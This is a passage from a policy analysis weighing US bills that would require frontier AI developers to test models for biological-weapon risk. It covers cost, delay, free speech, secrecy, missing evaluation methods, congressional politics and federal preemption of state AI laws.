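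Model A's developer would have duties under most of these proposals. With $2 billion in annual revenue, it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act if it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. It would need a licensed verifier only if it had spent $10 billion. Model C is below the 10^26 threshold in both the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, so its developer could still publish the weights without a test under either bill.

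### Delay and cost

A compulsory review could delay patients, scientists and other users from getting a useful model by a month or two, when companies release new models every few months. The American AI Security Act would limit the delay by setting a deadline for the review and allowing release if the government misses it. The FRONTIER Act would impose no waiting period. Delay is easiest to justify for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

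The cost argument usually concerns the number of different state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued at a conference on 1 December that inconsistent requirements hurt smaller businesses most. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it is almost no help in working out the cost of a biological test.

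That price is modest for the companies concerned. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have spent $1 billion on AI, and a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would cost about 0.2% of that. Cost is a much stronger objection to testing every academic DNA model, and Bloomfield and colleagues try to address it by limiting the duty to the most advanced models.

### Competition with China

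Opponents of regulation argue that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. For biology, they can add that an attacker blocked by a well-tested American model could download a Chinese one. Both the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would in principle apply to foreign developers that offer large models in the United States, but a fine would do little to deter a company with no American assets. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading them.

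This is a good reason to screen DNA orders and not rely on American testing alone, but a weaker argument against testing. The leading American developers already run biological evaluations while competing with China, so requiring them to do so would hardly slow them, though a long approval process might.

### Free speech

The Cato Institute suggested the June draft's implications for free expression as a subject for later study. Two kinds of duty could be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. A company might argue that having to publish a safety framework forces it to speak about a contested subject. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that the weights are a form of expression, as American courts have sometimes held about source code, and that requiring permission to publish them is censorship in advance.

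Supporters can reply that running a test is conduct rather than speech, and that governments often require companies to disclose facts about dangerous products. This argument is strong for a duty to test and report confidentially, but weaker for a requirement to get approval before release, particularly when a non-profit institute is publishing its research. The American AI Security Act would therefore probably face a harder constitutional challenge than the FRONTIER Act's frameworks, though its defenders could argue that a government can have no stronger justification than preventing an epidemic.

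### Keeping dangerous results secret

Detailed test results could help an attacker, and a government office that collected them would be an attractive target for spies. To address these risks, S. 2938 provides for classified testing. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety, but gives the Under Secretary the full text. It also exempts the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests.

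These rules mostly answer the objection, but they leave outside biologists unable to judge the tests. The FRONTIER Act would partly remedy this. If a federal or participating state official thinks too much of a verifier's published report is redacted, the Under Secretary would have to review the redactions within 30 days.

### Missing tests

The most serious objection in biology is that there is no agreed test to put into law. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because its central requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, uses the lack of tests to argue for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to do the work. It argues that testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but cannot say when they have tested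 enough to call it safe. It adds that a paying market for verification would draw investment and talent into the field.

The FRONTIER Act would require each verifier to propose its own methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. This is more flexible than writing a virology benchmark into a statute.

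The bill may set a licensing standard that verifiers cannot meet at first. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. If the science cannot support that finding for biological weapons, it might be that no honest applicant can qualify. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so it might never take effect.

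More funding would help CAISI. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). (The Associated Press gives the centre's budget as $10 million.) The FRONTIER Act contains no such funding.

### The White House and the new Congress

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws. Its officials have also opposed state bills directly, telling Utah's Senate majority leader in February that they were "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports but no government approval. It had cleared a House committee without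 dissent but later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The administration's position has shifted somewhat since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in what senior officials say and do about the dangers of AI. The June executive order on early access to new models followed, but it ruled out mandatory licensing under its own terms. In October, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (The Business Times) still reported that the administration had rejected calls for more oversight.

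Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November's elections, according to Lau and colleagues, and from January 2027 will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. The new majority will have to reintroduce any pending bills it wants to pass, because bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

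Democrats also cannot pass a testing law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the party will have. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Every bill discussed here has a Republican sponsor, but Republican support would have to grow a great deal for a bill to survive a veto. The News International also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic AI risks by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It could matter more than the House bills if it attracts senators from both parties.

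Democrats have other priorities, including planned investigations into chip exports and a scandal at Nvidia. Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

### The dispute over preemption

The dispute over state laws may be harder to settle than the one over testing. The main benefit to industry of accepting federal duties would be a single set of rules, and Trahan's federal floor, which states could exceed, would take away much of that benefit. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Politico reported on them, and she may go ahead without him.

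Her critics on the other side had objected to the June draft. It would have frozen some state laws on AI development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, wrote to oppose the freeze. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to three areas but set no end date.

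There is some common ground on the federal role. At the conference on 1 December, Fiefia argued that states should keep their authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An epidemic is one such risk. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which ordinary legal rules could resolve any direct conflicts. No state requires testing for biological risk, so Congress does not yet have a strong state protection to match in this area.

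With a floor, someone must decide whether a state law is "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) puts to the panel. A state duty to run a biological evaluation on models above 10^25 operations would plainly qualify. It is harder to compare an annual audit of every large developer with a federal review that is deeper but covers only the very largest developers.

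States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who won a Utah Senate seat, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. Congress looks more likely to pass a law on disclosure, audits and emergency powers than one that requires developers to test models for biological risk before release. The sponsors of the leading House bill have already agreed on most of what such a law would contain, and the president, who has rejected mandatory review, would have to concede less to sign it.
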